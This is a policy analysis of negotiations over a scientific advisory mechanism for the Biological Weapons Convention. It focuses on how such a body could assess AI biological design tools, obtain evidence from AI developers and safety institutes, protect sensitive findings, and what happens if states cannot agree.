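The Trieste report shows how scientific advice on AI can become outdated. In February 2024, its participants listed the limits of AI, including that protein design tools did not scale up to viruses. In the same week, the Arc Institute and its partners released Evo, a model trained on whole genomes of bacteria and phages. About 19 months later, in September 2025, researchers announced working phages designed with such models. The participants also thought AI could not reason its way to new hypotheses. By October 2025, according to the *International AI Safety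 Report 2025* (2025), AI "co-scientists" could in some cases generate hypotheses and design experiments on their own.

They had warned that such limits might not last, and their broader points have held up much better. They noted that AI produces digital designs, so an attacker still needs a laboratory, equipment and skilled people. They worried that someone might use AI to write false research papers about biological threats, which could damage trust in the Convention. They expected the main themes of their group discussions to stay relevant for at least five years, and so far they seem to be right.

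How long the advice stays useful therefore depends heavily on which question states ask. An answer to "How dangerous is this model?" would soon be out of date, but an answer to "What should a developer do before releasing a tool that can write a working viral genome?" could stay useful through several generations of models. Biological design tools also seem to change somewhat more slowly than chatbots. Evo 2 came out a year after Evo, so an annual report on design tools would be late but still have some use.

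Regular horizon scanning, a systematic search for developments before they become urgent, would help the mechanism choose such questions earlier. Forman and colleagues want the experts to draw on their own scientific networks and on publications, patents and industry trends. The October 2025 draft encourages governments to scan voluntarily and requires a broad study of new science for each Review Conference. The participants in Trieste suggested making AI a standing agenda item.

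The committee could also publish short updates between its annual reports, as the International AI Safety Report does. That report, which has advisers from about 30 countries, first appeared in January 2025 and was followed by a "key update" that October because waiting a full year seemed too long. Scanning only identifies subjects, though, so experts who spotted a worrying tool in January might still need states' approval to study it. More frequent updates would also mean more work for people who have other jobs.

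### Getting evidence from companies

AI developers have information about their models that nobody else has, including the results of dangerous-capability tests and records of attempted misuse. The mechanism could not require them to share it. The October 2025 draft lists biological companies, but not AI companies, among the places where committee members might work. The chair of a temporary group could invite people from industry, but they would choose what to tell the group.

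Government AI institutes could supply some of the missing evidence. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test leading models, sometimes before release, under agreements with the developers. One of their scientists could join a temporary group, or an institute could answer written questions. Using the institutes in these ways would be the most practical way to get recent results without creating a new testing body.

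It would also create a problem of trust. Most of the institutes belong to rich countries, and developers give them access on condition that they protect confidential information. When governments launched an international network of these institutes in November 2024, its ten members included Kenya but neither China nor Russia. A Russian expert would have little reason to accept a British or American summary of tests that outsiders could not repeat. China would presumably also be unwilling to give the institutes' staff access to its companies' models. The committee could ask institutes from rival countries to run the same harmless test on an open-weight model, which they could all download. That would show whether their methods agreed, but it wouldn't provide information about closed models.

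New reporting rules could also help. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes an early-warning system in which developers and others report worrying capabilities to a government office, which passes the reports to the agencies that can respond. The European Union already requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), though it partly exempts openly released models. Governments could send the mechanism summaries of such reports. They would be slowest to share those that embarrassed a domestic company they favored or revealed a weakness they hoped to exploit.

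### Secrets among 25 nationalities

Some evidence would be dangerous to share. For example, a full explanation of how researchers got around a model's safeguards could help someone else do the same. The Reporting Committee would have up to 25 members from many countries, and some might work for defence ministries that suspect one another of breaking the Convention. Under the August 2026 compromise, its reports would also go through the Review Group, which could have 189 members.

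The October 2025 draft provides some basic protection for sensitive information. Meetings are closed, and members must not use what they learn for purposes contrary to the Convention. Experts should give "assurances of confidentiality, as appropriate". But the draft doesn't set levels of secrecy or a procedure for storing sensitive files, and the heaviest penalty for a leak would be dismissal.

Tiered access would be better. Everyone could read the conclusions, governments could request a fuller technical version, and the most hazardous details would stay with whoever produced them. The Microsoft team that redesigned toxins to test DNA screening similarly placed its sensitive data with IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva that checks who is asking and why before granting access.

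A non-profit organisation can refuse a suspicious applicant, but a treaty body would find it very hard to refuse one of its own members. Countries outside the inner tier would also complain of discrimination, with some justification, because they would be paying for advice whose basis they could not examine. The committee can avoid part of this dispute by asking for less information. To recommend a safeguard, it usually needs to know that an existing one failed, how often, and how skilled the people who defeated it were, but seldom the method they used.

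### Finding the right experts

Few people understand both virology and the training of large AI models, and many of them work for the companies whose products the committee would assess. The Trieste participants noted that a temporary group of virologists, microbiologists, biochemists, AI specialists and people who already work across these fields could help assess AI-designed proteins and pathogens. Such a group is the obvious remedy, and 15 members would be enough if states chose them well.

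A temporary group would lose its expertise when it disbanded. States could instead create a standing group on AI, which would remember earlier findings and could update them quickly. But the October 2025 draft provides only for temporary groups, so negotiators would have to reopen its structure. Governments worried about other technologies would ask for standing groups too. A standing agenda item on AI, supported by a temporary group whenever a question needs one, would provide most of the benefit with much less argument.

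The rule that members must be citizens of states parties does not greatly limit the choice of AI specialists, because the Convention's 189 parties include nearly all the countries with large AI industries. Israel is the most important exception, but its specialists could still contribute to a temporary group by invitation.

Nomination by governments may exclude more useful people. For example, China and the United States would both be entitled to nominate a Chinese citizen who designs biological models at an American company, but quite possibly neither would. China might not choose someone who works for a foreign competitor, and the United States might prefer an American. An open call for candidates, which Forman and colleagues recommend, would at least bring such people to a government's attention.

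Poorer countries have few specialists, who may already be overworked. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) notes that many delegations have few staff and little money, and suggests that non-governmental organisations help them with technical subjects. Training would be useful, but one year's reporting cycle is too short to train someone to judge a model's biological abilities independently.

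### Agreeing about disputed evidence

The experts would adopt their reports by consensus, but informed people disagree about this subject. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* called the evidence that AI could soon help people develop biological weapons "limited and contested", and noted that AI is more useful at some stages of the work than at others. One expert could accurately cite the study in which novices using AI beat specialists on computer-based problems, while another could accurately cite the study in which beginners in the laboratory did no better with AI.

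At a UNIDIR event in Geneva in August 2026, people with experience of scientific advisory bodies said that openly recording dissent can be more useful than hiding it. Recording dissent helps when experts disagree about science, but it helps less when a government has told its expert what to think, because the dissent then reveals only that government's position.

The committee could reduce the problem by agreeing on the test before seeing the result. For example, members might decide that developers of similar models should add certain safeguards if people with AI completed a specified harmless task twice as often as people without it. An expert who had accepted the test would find it hard to reject it later just because the result was inconvenient.

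Even a good test may not give a clear answer. The Active Site trial, for example, would probably have missed a doubling of the odds of success. Larger trials cost more and take longer, while cheaper tests on a computer can exaggerate what people would achieve in a laboratory. Choosing the threshold is also partly political, since it depends on how much risk governments will accept. The experts could explain what each threshold would mean and leave the choice to states.

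### Advice that no company has to follow

The mechanism's recommendations would affect developers only indirectly. Its experts would advise states, and each government would decide whether to change its laws or put pressure on companies. Forman and colleagues warn that international scientific bodies are often little known in national capitals, so their influence depends on delegates passing the advice on to their governments.

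Many governments would have little existing oversight to build on. Forman and colleagues cite a 2021 index in which 183 of 195 countries had no national oversight of dual-use research of concern, meaning research whose results someone could readily misuse. A country that does not yet supervise risky laboratory work is unlikely to start by supervising AI models.

At first, adoption by the few countries where the leading developers work, above all the United States and China, matters more than universal adoption. If both accepted a recommendation, it would affect most of the strongest models. But open-weight models released in other countries would remain a problem. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that there is no binding system for verifying who has access to models.

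The mechanism would have the best chance of influencing companies if it wrote advice that regulators and insurers could use. Developers already publish their own safety thresholds, but a government that wanted to regulate developers would need a standard to hold them to. Advice from experts in many countries would have more authority than one company's policy, even without legal force. Companies would ignore the advice if it was vague or two years out of date.

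### What a useful report would contain

Common definitions would be the easiest thing for the mechanism to produce. Diplomats use "AI" for chatbots, protein design software and laboratory robots, which carry different risks and need different rules. The Trieste participants thought states could benefit from a primer that defines terms, gives examples, and describes the resources needed to turn a digital design into a physical product. The Reporting Committee could write one in its first year without secret evidence, and delegates could then stop arguing about these systems as if they were all the same.

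A shared risk assessment would be more valuable and harder to write. It should consider beginners, trained scientists and governments separately, and cover each stage from design to production and release. Each finding would need a level of confidence, along with a date and the models tested so that readers could tell when it was outdated. One possible starting point, which UNIDIR describes, is RAND's Risk Index Observatory. It grades AI-enabled biological tools by risk so that governments can concentrate on the few most dangerous ones. The assessment should also compare AI with older methods. Some people in Trieste feared that attention to AI would distract governments from traditional threats, which may offer attackers an easier route.

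The third product would be model national measures, draft rules that a government could adapt. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* describes several that could suit a powerful design tool. Developers could limit access to people with an institutional affiliation and a reasonable use for the tool. DNA companies could develop screening that looks beyond similarity to known pathogens. A tool could also attach a signed certificate to each design, recording the functions its user requested. A DNA company could check the certificate before filling an order.

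The certificate is ingenious, but it would work only if most DNA companies demanded one. Someone with a downloaded tool could remove the feature, and a customer refused by one company could try another. Better screening would be more reliable because it would catch a dangerous order whichever tool produced the design. States would not have to start from nothing, since IBBIS already offers DNA companies free screening software that, according to UNIDIR, accounts for more than 50 regulatory frameworks.

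Model measures would also have to address poorer countries' access. The Trieste participants thought AI tools could narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, but that the cost and expertise they require could also widen it. A rule that admitted only users from well-known institutions might be better at keeping out a vaccine researcher in Kampala than a determined government. The committee could recommend that any access check include a quick appeal and a way for small laboratories to qualify. States that care most about Article X would be much more likely to accept safeguards on those terms.

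## What if states cannot agree, and who else could do the job?

The advisory mechanism could fail even though most delegations support it, because it is part of a package that any government can block if it dislikes another part. As of 7 December 2026, when the Working Group opened its last scheduled session, nobody knew whether delegations would agree. If they do not, other bodies could supply much of the science on AI and biological weapons, but none answers to the Convention's members or has the job of advising them on the treaty.

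### Why the two mechanisms come together

CBW Events judged in August 2024 that states were unlikely to adopt a mechanism for scientific advice without one for international cooperation, or the reverse, though the two subjects are separate. The link comes from the bargain in Article X, under which states accepted the ban in return for cooperation on peaceful biology. Most Western governments stress the security half of this bargain. Many poorer countries see access to peaceful biology as a key reason to spend scarce money and officials' time on the Convention.

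Their case rests on security as well as fairness. A country needs much the same laboratories, disease surveillance and trained staff whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate, and at first it may not know which it faces. Helping a poor country's public health laboratory therefore also helps defend against biological weapons, and other countries benefit if the laboratory detects a contagious disease early. Cooperation could also improve the scientific mechanism. In December 2024 some delegations worried that countries with no experts to nominate in the relevant fields would go unheard, and training people in those countries would be the obvious remedy.

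The drawback is that advice on AI has to wait while diplomats negotiate the rules of a trust fund. In December 2024, delegations already considered the scientific proposal the more mature of the two. Governments would at least have had fewer things to object to if it had been put forward on its own.

### A fund without agreed donors

Like the scientific mechanism, the cooperation mechanism would have a large body and a small one: an Advisory Group open to every state party, and a Steering Group to oversee the projects and the fund that pays for them. The mechanism would depend on donors because contributions to the fund would be voluntary. According to India, the talks began with mandatory contributions, and negotiators switched to voluntary ones in search of consensus.

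CBW Events reported that in February 2026 delegates discussed letting a state party observe the Steering Group if it gave more than 10 per cent of the fund's annual target, with a 20 per cent threshold for donors that are not states parties. Some delegates thought this would give funders too much influence, while others thought nobody would give much without it. Russia objected because it disputes the right of observers to speak at the Convention's meetings.

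Some delegates feared that rules in the December 2024 draft would shut out countries that needed help. The draft asked countries to share the cost of projects they received, and added extra steps for any country that had been behind on its dues for three years or more. Delegations agreed on a paragraph about cost-sharing in February 2026, after India consulted them.

By August the main argument was over whether donors that are not states parties, such as the European Union, could pay into the fund. The Netherlands warned that it was unlikely to contribute separately if the EU could not. The United States objected to text allowing such donors, but every other delegation that spoke in the open debate on 18 August supported allowing them. CBW Events found the American concerns unclear and thought they reflected a change in US policy.

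The next day Canada and South Africa, which were leading small-group talks on the fund, reported that an unnamed delegation wanted to limit contributions to countries bound by the Convention. They tried to resolve this by splitting the paragraph into one part for states parties and another for everyone else. States would approve outside donations through a silence procedure, which some delegations disliked because an objector could stay anonymous.

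Ambassador Meyer then asked delegations to accept a single sentence encouraging all states parties to contribute according to their capacities. Niger refused until delegations had settled the question of other donors, and Germany also wanted the two points agreed together. "So far, thanks to Niger, we have no contributions," Meyer said, according to the automatic United Nations transcript. Niger's position made sense, because accepting the sentence about states first would have left it with less to bargain with when the talks turned to outside money. Delegations still had not agreed on the fund by the end of the week.

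Richard Guthrie of CBW Events has suggested judging the mechanism by whether it attracts money that would not otherwise be available. If donors only move their existing projects into the fund, he wrote in December 2025, the mechanism will have made no practical difference. He was struck that delegates rarely asked how to attract new money, and noted that many of those proposing amendments had clearly never worked on a development project. By this test the American restriction would do real damage, because it would exclude a large potential donor from a voluntary fund.

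### Sanctions and export licences

The oldest dispute in the package is about what governments may refuse to sell. Iran and some other states argue that economic sanctions, which UN documents often call "unilateral coercive measures", and refusals to license exports for peaceful use are incompatible with Article X. Exporting countries want to keep deciding for themselves what to license, because much of the equipment is dual use. Delegations have argued about this at length at each Review Conference without finding a text that satisfies everyone.

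In August 2026 Meyer asked India and Norway to look for a compromise. India's delegate described "a very slim and a very narrow landing zone". Under the proposal, the Advisory Group would become the place where states discuss opportunities for cooperation and obstacles to it. States could submit national reports, and the group could produce factual reports on how to strengthen cooperation. The proposal would not change any export decisions, but a country that had been refused vaccines or equipment could raise the matter in a regular forum.

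States were still debating the wording of the compromise at the closing meeting on 21 August, according to the United Nations transcript. The draft said that the Advisory Group "should" provide a factual report. The United States wanted "may", which an earlier version had used, and was concerned about what stronger wording would imply for reporting. Iran wanted "will". France suggested leaving all three verbs in the text for the time being. Cuba asked for "obstacles" instead of "challenges".

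Importing countries want a regular report on obstacles because it would give them a written record of their complaints, and a country that imposes sanctions might not want one for the same reason. But a factual report could not overturn a sanction, so the United States would give up little by accepting "should", and Iran would gain less from "will" than it hopes.

### The night the talks stopped

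The Working Group came close to an early success in December 2024. Meyer planned for states to adopt the two mechanisms at a special conference in 2025, without waiting for agreement on verification and the other topics. This followed the schedule the group had agreed on by consensus in March 2023, which reserved days for the mechanisms only in 2023 and 2024.

On the evening of Thursday 12 December 2024, with one day left, Russia halted the closed consultations. The dispute was over whether paragraph 16 of the 2022 conference's decisions applied to the paragraphs on the two mechanisms. According to Meyer's account the next morning, Russia's interpretation meant that the group had to finish every agenda item before either mechanism could start. Leonardo Bencini, who had presided over the 2022 conference, said Russia had misread the text.

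Meyer told delegates that under this approach the mechanisms would at best "be born old" one day. He said he had thought the devil was only in the details, but now saw that it was in the room. Guthrie called Meyer's speech the most furious he had seen in international diplomacy. Nearly 40 statements followed, many expressing regret, and the session closed without even a procedural report. None of Russia's usual allies publicly endorsed what it had done.

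Iran had taken a similar position more openly two days earlier, when its delegate said, "Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed." Guthrie treated Iran's position as substantive and Russia's as the use of procedure to prevent discussion. The distinction is fair, but the result was the same, since both governments wanted the mechanisms to wait for the rest of the package.

Supporters looked for a way round the objection. Britain, speaking also for the United States, confirmed that the governments that keep the official copies of the treaty would convene a special conference if a majority of members asked for one. France prepared a declaration for states to sign. A majority can call such a conference, but delegates there would normally still need consensus to decide anything. The conference did not take place in 2025.

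The disruption continued at the annual Meeting of States Parties the following Monday. None of the three regional groups would nominate a chair. Bulgaria's ambassador eventually agreed to preside, but only so that delegates could adopt a report and set the next year's dates. They met for about 25 minutes, although states had paid for 18 hours of meetings.

### From half the text to 93.5 per cent

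The talks recovered better than many people had expected. Meyer stayed on as chair, and in August 2025 delegates received a first version of a single text covering all the topics. In December 2025 they worked on a 29-page draft but had reached only the top of page 21 when the session closed. Guthrie complained that Iran kept reopening points on which no other delegation had agreed with it. The group scheduled an extra session for February at short notice to keep up momentum.

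| Date | Stage | Share of text agreed | Kind of agreement |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 12 December 2025 | End of seventh session | About 50% | Formal |
| 9 February 2026 | Start of eighth session | About 60% | Formal or informal |
| 13 February 2026 | End of eighth session | 75% | Formal or informal |
| 18 August 2026 | Second day of ninth session | 90.6% | Formal |
| 21 August 2026 | End of ninth session | 93.5% | Formal or informal |

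The figures are not quite comparable, because some include passages that delegates had settled only in informal talks. Even so, the share of agreed text rose most between February and the second day of the August session, after roughly monthly consultations. Over the rest of the session, formally agreed text rose only from 90.6 to 93.1 per cent.

The percentage of text agreed is also a poor guide to how hard the rest will be to settle. One of the hardest remaining disputes is over two words, "by consensus". Unsettled matters in August included the fund, sanctions, the powers of the annual meeting and parts of the section on verification. Meyer warned in February that the remaining passages might be the most difficult, and that they reflected political choices more than a need for clarification.

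Two practical problems have slowed the talks. Diplomats change posts every three or four years, and by February 2026 perhaps only a handful of those in the room had been through the training on scientific advice that organisations ran before the 2022 conference. Small delegations also struggled when Meyer moved the August talks into parallel groups, because several had only one person available most of the time. Australia's delegate asked for more time to study a compromise on confidence-building because the delegation could not be in every room at once, but Australia said later that afternoon that it could accept the text.

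### What Russia, Iran and the United States want

Russia presents its objections mainly as a defence of the rules. It argues that Review Conferences should take the important decisions, rather than the weaker annual meeting, and that the new bodies should work by consensus. A government that expects to lose votes has good reason to want a consensus rule. After comments by NATO and the EU, Russia also said that observers should not criticise states parties in official proceedings. Its timing has made these arguments harder to take at face value. It raised its reading of paragraph 16 on the second-to-last day of a two-week session, and in February 2026, three years into the process, it described the discussion as a "first reading" of the text.

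Iran's main demand is balance among all the topics, including the cooperation that Article X promises. Its insistence on a complete package makes sense, because Western governments would have little reason to return to the subject of sanctions if they got a scientific body and a group on verification first. Iran also wants states to address attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities, the subject of the only working paper that any government had submitted when the August 2026 session opened. A week before that session, Iranian and Russian ministers met and promised closer cooperation in several forums, naming the Convention among them.

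The United States' objections have been less about principle and more about detail. It has opposed outside donors, the reporting language, and wording on geographical and gender balance, and has tried to narrow the scope of verification. In August it proposed deleting a reference to the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for scientists that Chinese, American and international institutions wrote together. Iran offered to "take note" of the guidelines. China said it had already accepted "acknowledge" instead of "endorse" and would not accept anything weaker.

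These three governments do not form a bloc. Russia and the United States took different positions on the Tianjin guidelines. On the last day of the August session, Iran and the United States both asked for more time to consider a proposal on confidence-building, but a chair who satisfies one of the three can easily lose another's support. Stronger language on cooperation would please Iran but worry the United States, and giving the annual meeting a larger role on scientific reports would suit the United States but be unacceptable to Russia.

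### The last scheduled week

The tenth session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. UNODA lists two three-hour meetings a day, which gives delegates 30 hours of formal negotiating time. As of 7 December there was no result. The Meeting of States Parties is scheduled for 14 to 16 December.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened the week with a video message saying that "technology is outpacing the institutional capacity to govern it," according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. He warned that AI and other innovations were making biology's destructive power easier to obtain and faster to use. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that he also said the Convention lacked a scientific body, a cooperation mechanism and verification. He urged delegates to agree on their report that week and to give the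 new mechanisms enough staff and money.

His message may help delegates who need to persuade their capitals that the subject matters. But he mostly repeated arguments that nearly everyone in the room already accepts, and he has no vote. The governments holding out disagree about sanctions, procedure and money, not about whether biology is changing quickly.

Bencini gave a blunter warning on 21 August, his last working day in Geneva. He was optimistic about December, but told delegates that "if we don't find an agreement, the whole process risks imploding". He said they would then be back where they were in 2021, before the conference that created the Working Group, because states would not repeat what they had done since.

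He may have been trying to pressure delegates, and he said he hoped his words would make them more flexible. His prediction is still plausible, and Guthrie also doubts that many states would pay for four more years of a process that might produce nothing. But diplomats often save their final concessions for the last hours, so the slow pace in August does not prove that the talks will fail in December.

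### What could states do after a failure?

If the group adopts no report, the 2027 Review Conference could still adopt the draft text on the advisory mechanism directly, or give negotiators more time. But it would need the consent of the same governments. A more likely result is another cautious promise like the one made in 2022, which would delay the first scientific report until well into the 2030s.

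States could also vote. The rules of procedure for the Convention's meetings allow it, but members have never done so, because each knows it could be in the minority next time. After the collapse of December 2024, Guthrie asked whether voting might be the lesser of two evils. The argument for a vote is stronger for scientific advice than for verification, since advice places no duty on the states that are outvoted. But those states might refuse to nominate experts or pay their share. A mechanism without Russian scientists could still explain what AI models do, though Russia could easily dismiss anything it wrote about a disputed outbreak.

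Some individual delegates have started to ask whether a different forum might do better. Several other forums already exist, and they differ in what they are allowed to study and what evidence they can get.

| Body | Mandate | Membership | Access to evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science function under the Geneva Protocol | Use of chemical and biological weapons | The Protocol's roughly 146 parties | Could draw on UN investigations of alleged use | An idea, with no formal proposal |
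| UN scientific panel on AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI outside the military field | 40 experts serving as individuals | Mostly published research | Members appointed in February 2026 |
| International AI Safety Report | Risks and capabilities of general-purpose AI | About 100 experts, with advisers from some 30 countries | Published research and what developers choose to share | Second edition in February 2026 |
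| Network of government AI institutes | Methods for testing advanced AI | Ten founding members, without China or Russia | Some institutes test leading models before release | Active, under a new name |
| Secretary-General's scientific board | Advice to the UN's leadership on science | Outside scientists and UN agencies' chief scientists | No power to demand evidence | Depends on the next Secretary-General |
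| World Health Organization | Public health | Nearly all countries, but not the United States | Governments' outbreak reports and laboratory networks | Active, with talks on sharing pathogens unfinished |
| Non-governmental forums | Whatever their organisers choose | By invitation | Voluntary contributions from companies and researchers | Active |

### The Geneva Protocol

Guthrie calls the Geneva Protocol of 1925 an obvious choice for states that want to leave the present talks behind. Its scope would cover investigations of alleged use and scientific advice to support them. It has no equivalent of the Convention's Article X, so negotiators would not have to balance a scientific mechanism against a cooperation mechanism. Its members also include Egypt, Israel and Syria, which have not joined the Convention.

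The Protocol has no meetings, staff or budget, so states would have to start from scratch. They could save time by going through the UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority vote. In 1982, despite Soviet opposition, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to investigate reported violations of the Protocol. The Assembly could similarly ask for a group of scientists to advise on how investigators should recognise an AI-designed pathogen and trace its origin.

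That would be useful, but it would cover only part of the problem. The Protocol bans only use, so it does not address what safeguards developers should put on biological design tools. Some poorer countries might also oppose the move because it would leave out the benefits they get from the bargain, and a General Assembly resolution needs their votes.

### Three sources of advice on AI

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. In February 2026 it approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. They serve for three years as individuals, and their annual reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. Because its members come from every region and include nationals of the United States, China and Russia, the panel has a better claim than most bodies to speak to states on different sides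 of political divides.

The panel's mandate leaves out the military field. It could explain how AI speeds up vaccine research or how well a model solves laboratory problems, but it might exceed its mandate if it examined what a state weapons programme could do with the same model. The panel also has to cover the effects of AI on jobs, education, human rights and much else, so biology will get only a small share of its attention.

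The International AI Safety Report is closer to what the Convention needs. It grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. It regularly covers biological weapons. The United States supported the first edition but not the second. The report summarises research and makes no policy recommendations. A Reporting Committee could save months of work by starting from its chapter on biology, but would have to determine for itself what the findings mean for export controls, national laws or Article I.

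Government AI institutes have test results that neither of those groups can obtain, though they cannot share all of them. Their network changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and focuses on making tests comparable. Its best contribution to the Convention would be an agreed way to measure uplift.

### The UN's scientists and the World Health Organization

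UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up his Scientific Advisory Board in 2023, and it includes seven outside scientists and the chief scientists of UN agencies. It could produce a short briefing on AI and biology far more quickly than a treaty body. But it advises the Secretary-General, not the Convention's members. Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, and his successor will decide what to do with the board.

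The World Health Organization has much more practical experience. It works with laboratories around the world, and the International Health Regulations require governments to report serious outbreaks to it, whatever their cause. In 2022 it published guidance on preventing the misuse of biology, which governments could extend to AI tools. It can also give the UN Secretary-General technical support in investigating alleged use of biological weapons.

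The WHO has good reasons not to go further. Health ministries might report outbreaks more slowly if they thought a report could lead to an accusation, and early reporting saves lives. The organisation also lost its largest traditional funder when the United States left in January 2026. Its evidence on disease could greatly help the advisory mechanism, but the WHO would be poorly placed to judge whether a state had broken the Convention.

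Moving the discussion to WHO would not end the dispute over sharing either. WHO members are negotiating a system under which countries would share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and receive a fair share of the resulting vaccines and medicines. WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026) reports that they were still working on it when their eighth meeting ended on 18 September. Much of the argument repeats the one over Article X, with poorer countries asking what they will get in return for cooperating.

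### Forums outside governments

Non-governmental groups can move fastest because they choose their own topics and participants. NTI runs the AIxBio Global Forum, which brings together specialists in AI, biology and security. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, lets companies compare how they test models for dangerous biological abilities. IBBIS works on screening DNA orders.

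These groups can discuss a new model within weeks of its release, and company scientists may speak more freely among themselves than in front of government delegations. They are the most likely source of practical safeguards, but most of their money and many of their participants come from a few rich countries, and governments that did not take part have little reason to accept their conclusions. Russia or Iran could reasonably ask why advice from an American foundation or company should affect how they carry out a treaty.

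### What only a treaty body could do

Between them, these bodies could provide most of the facts about AI that the Convention's members need. A treaty body would add little if it only repeated this work more slowly.

States parties could ask the mechanism about their own obligations, for example whether a national law that does not cover biological design tools still meets the requirements of Article IV. Its experts could set out the technical facts and the options, and a Review Conference could use these to agree on a shared understanding of the treaty. No outside body has a way to bring about such a decision, and none gives every member a seat for its own expert, as the Review Group would. The mechanism's experts could also advise the proposed group on verification, which will need to know what AI tools can reliably detect.

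States can use the existing evidence without waiting for the mechanism. The 2027 Review Conference has to consider new science in any case. The Implementation Support Unit could draw on these bodies' published findings for its background paper, and delegates could invite some of the scientists to explain them. Russia might object if the scientists came as observers, but governments choose their own delegations, so any of them could bring a scientist to Geneva as an adviser.
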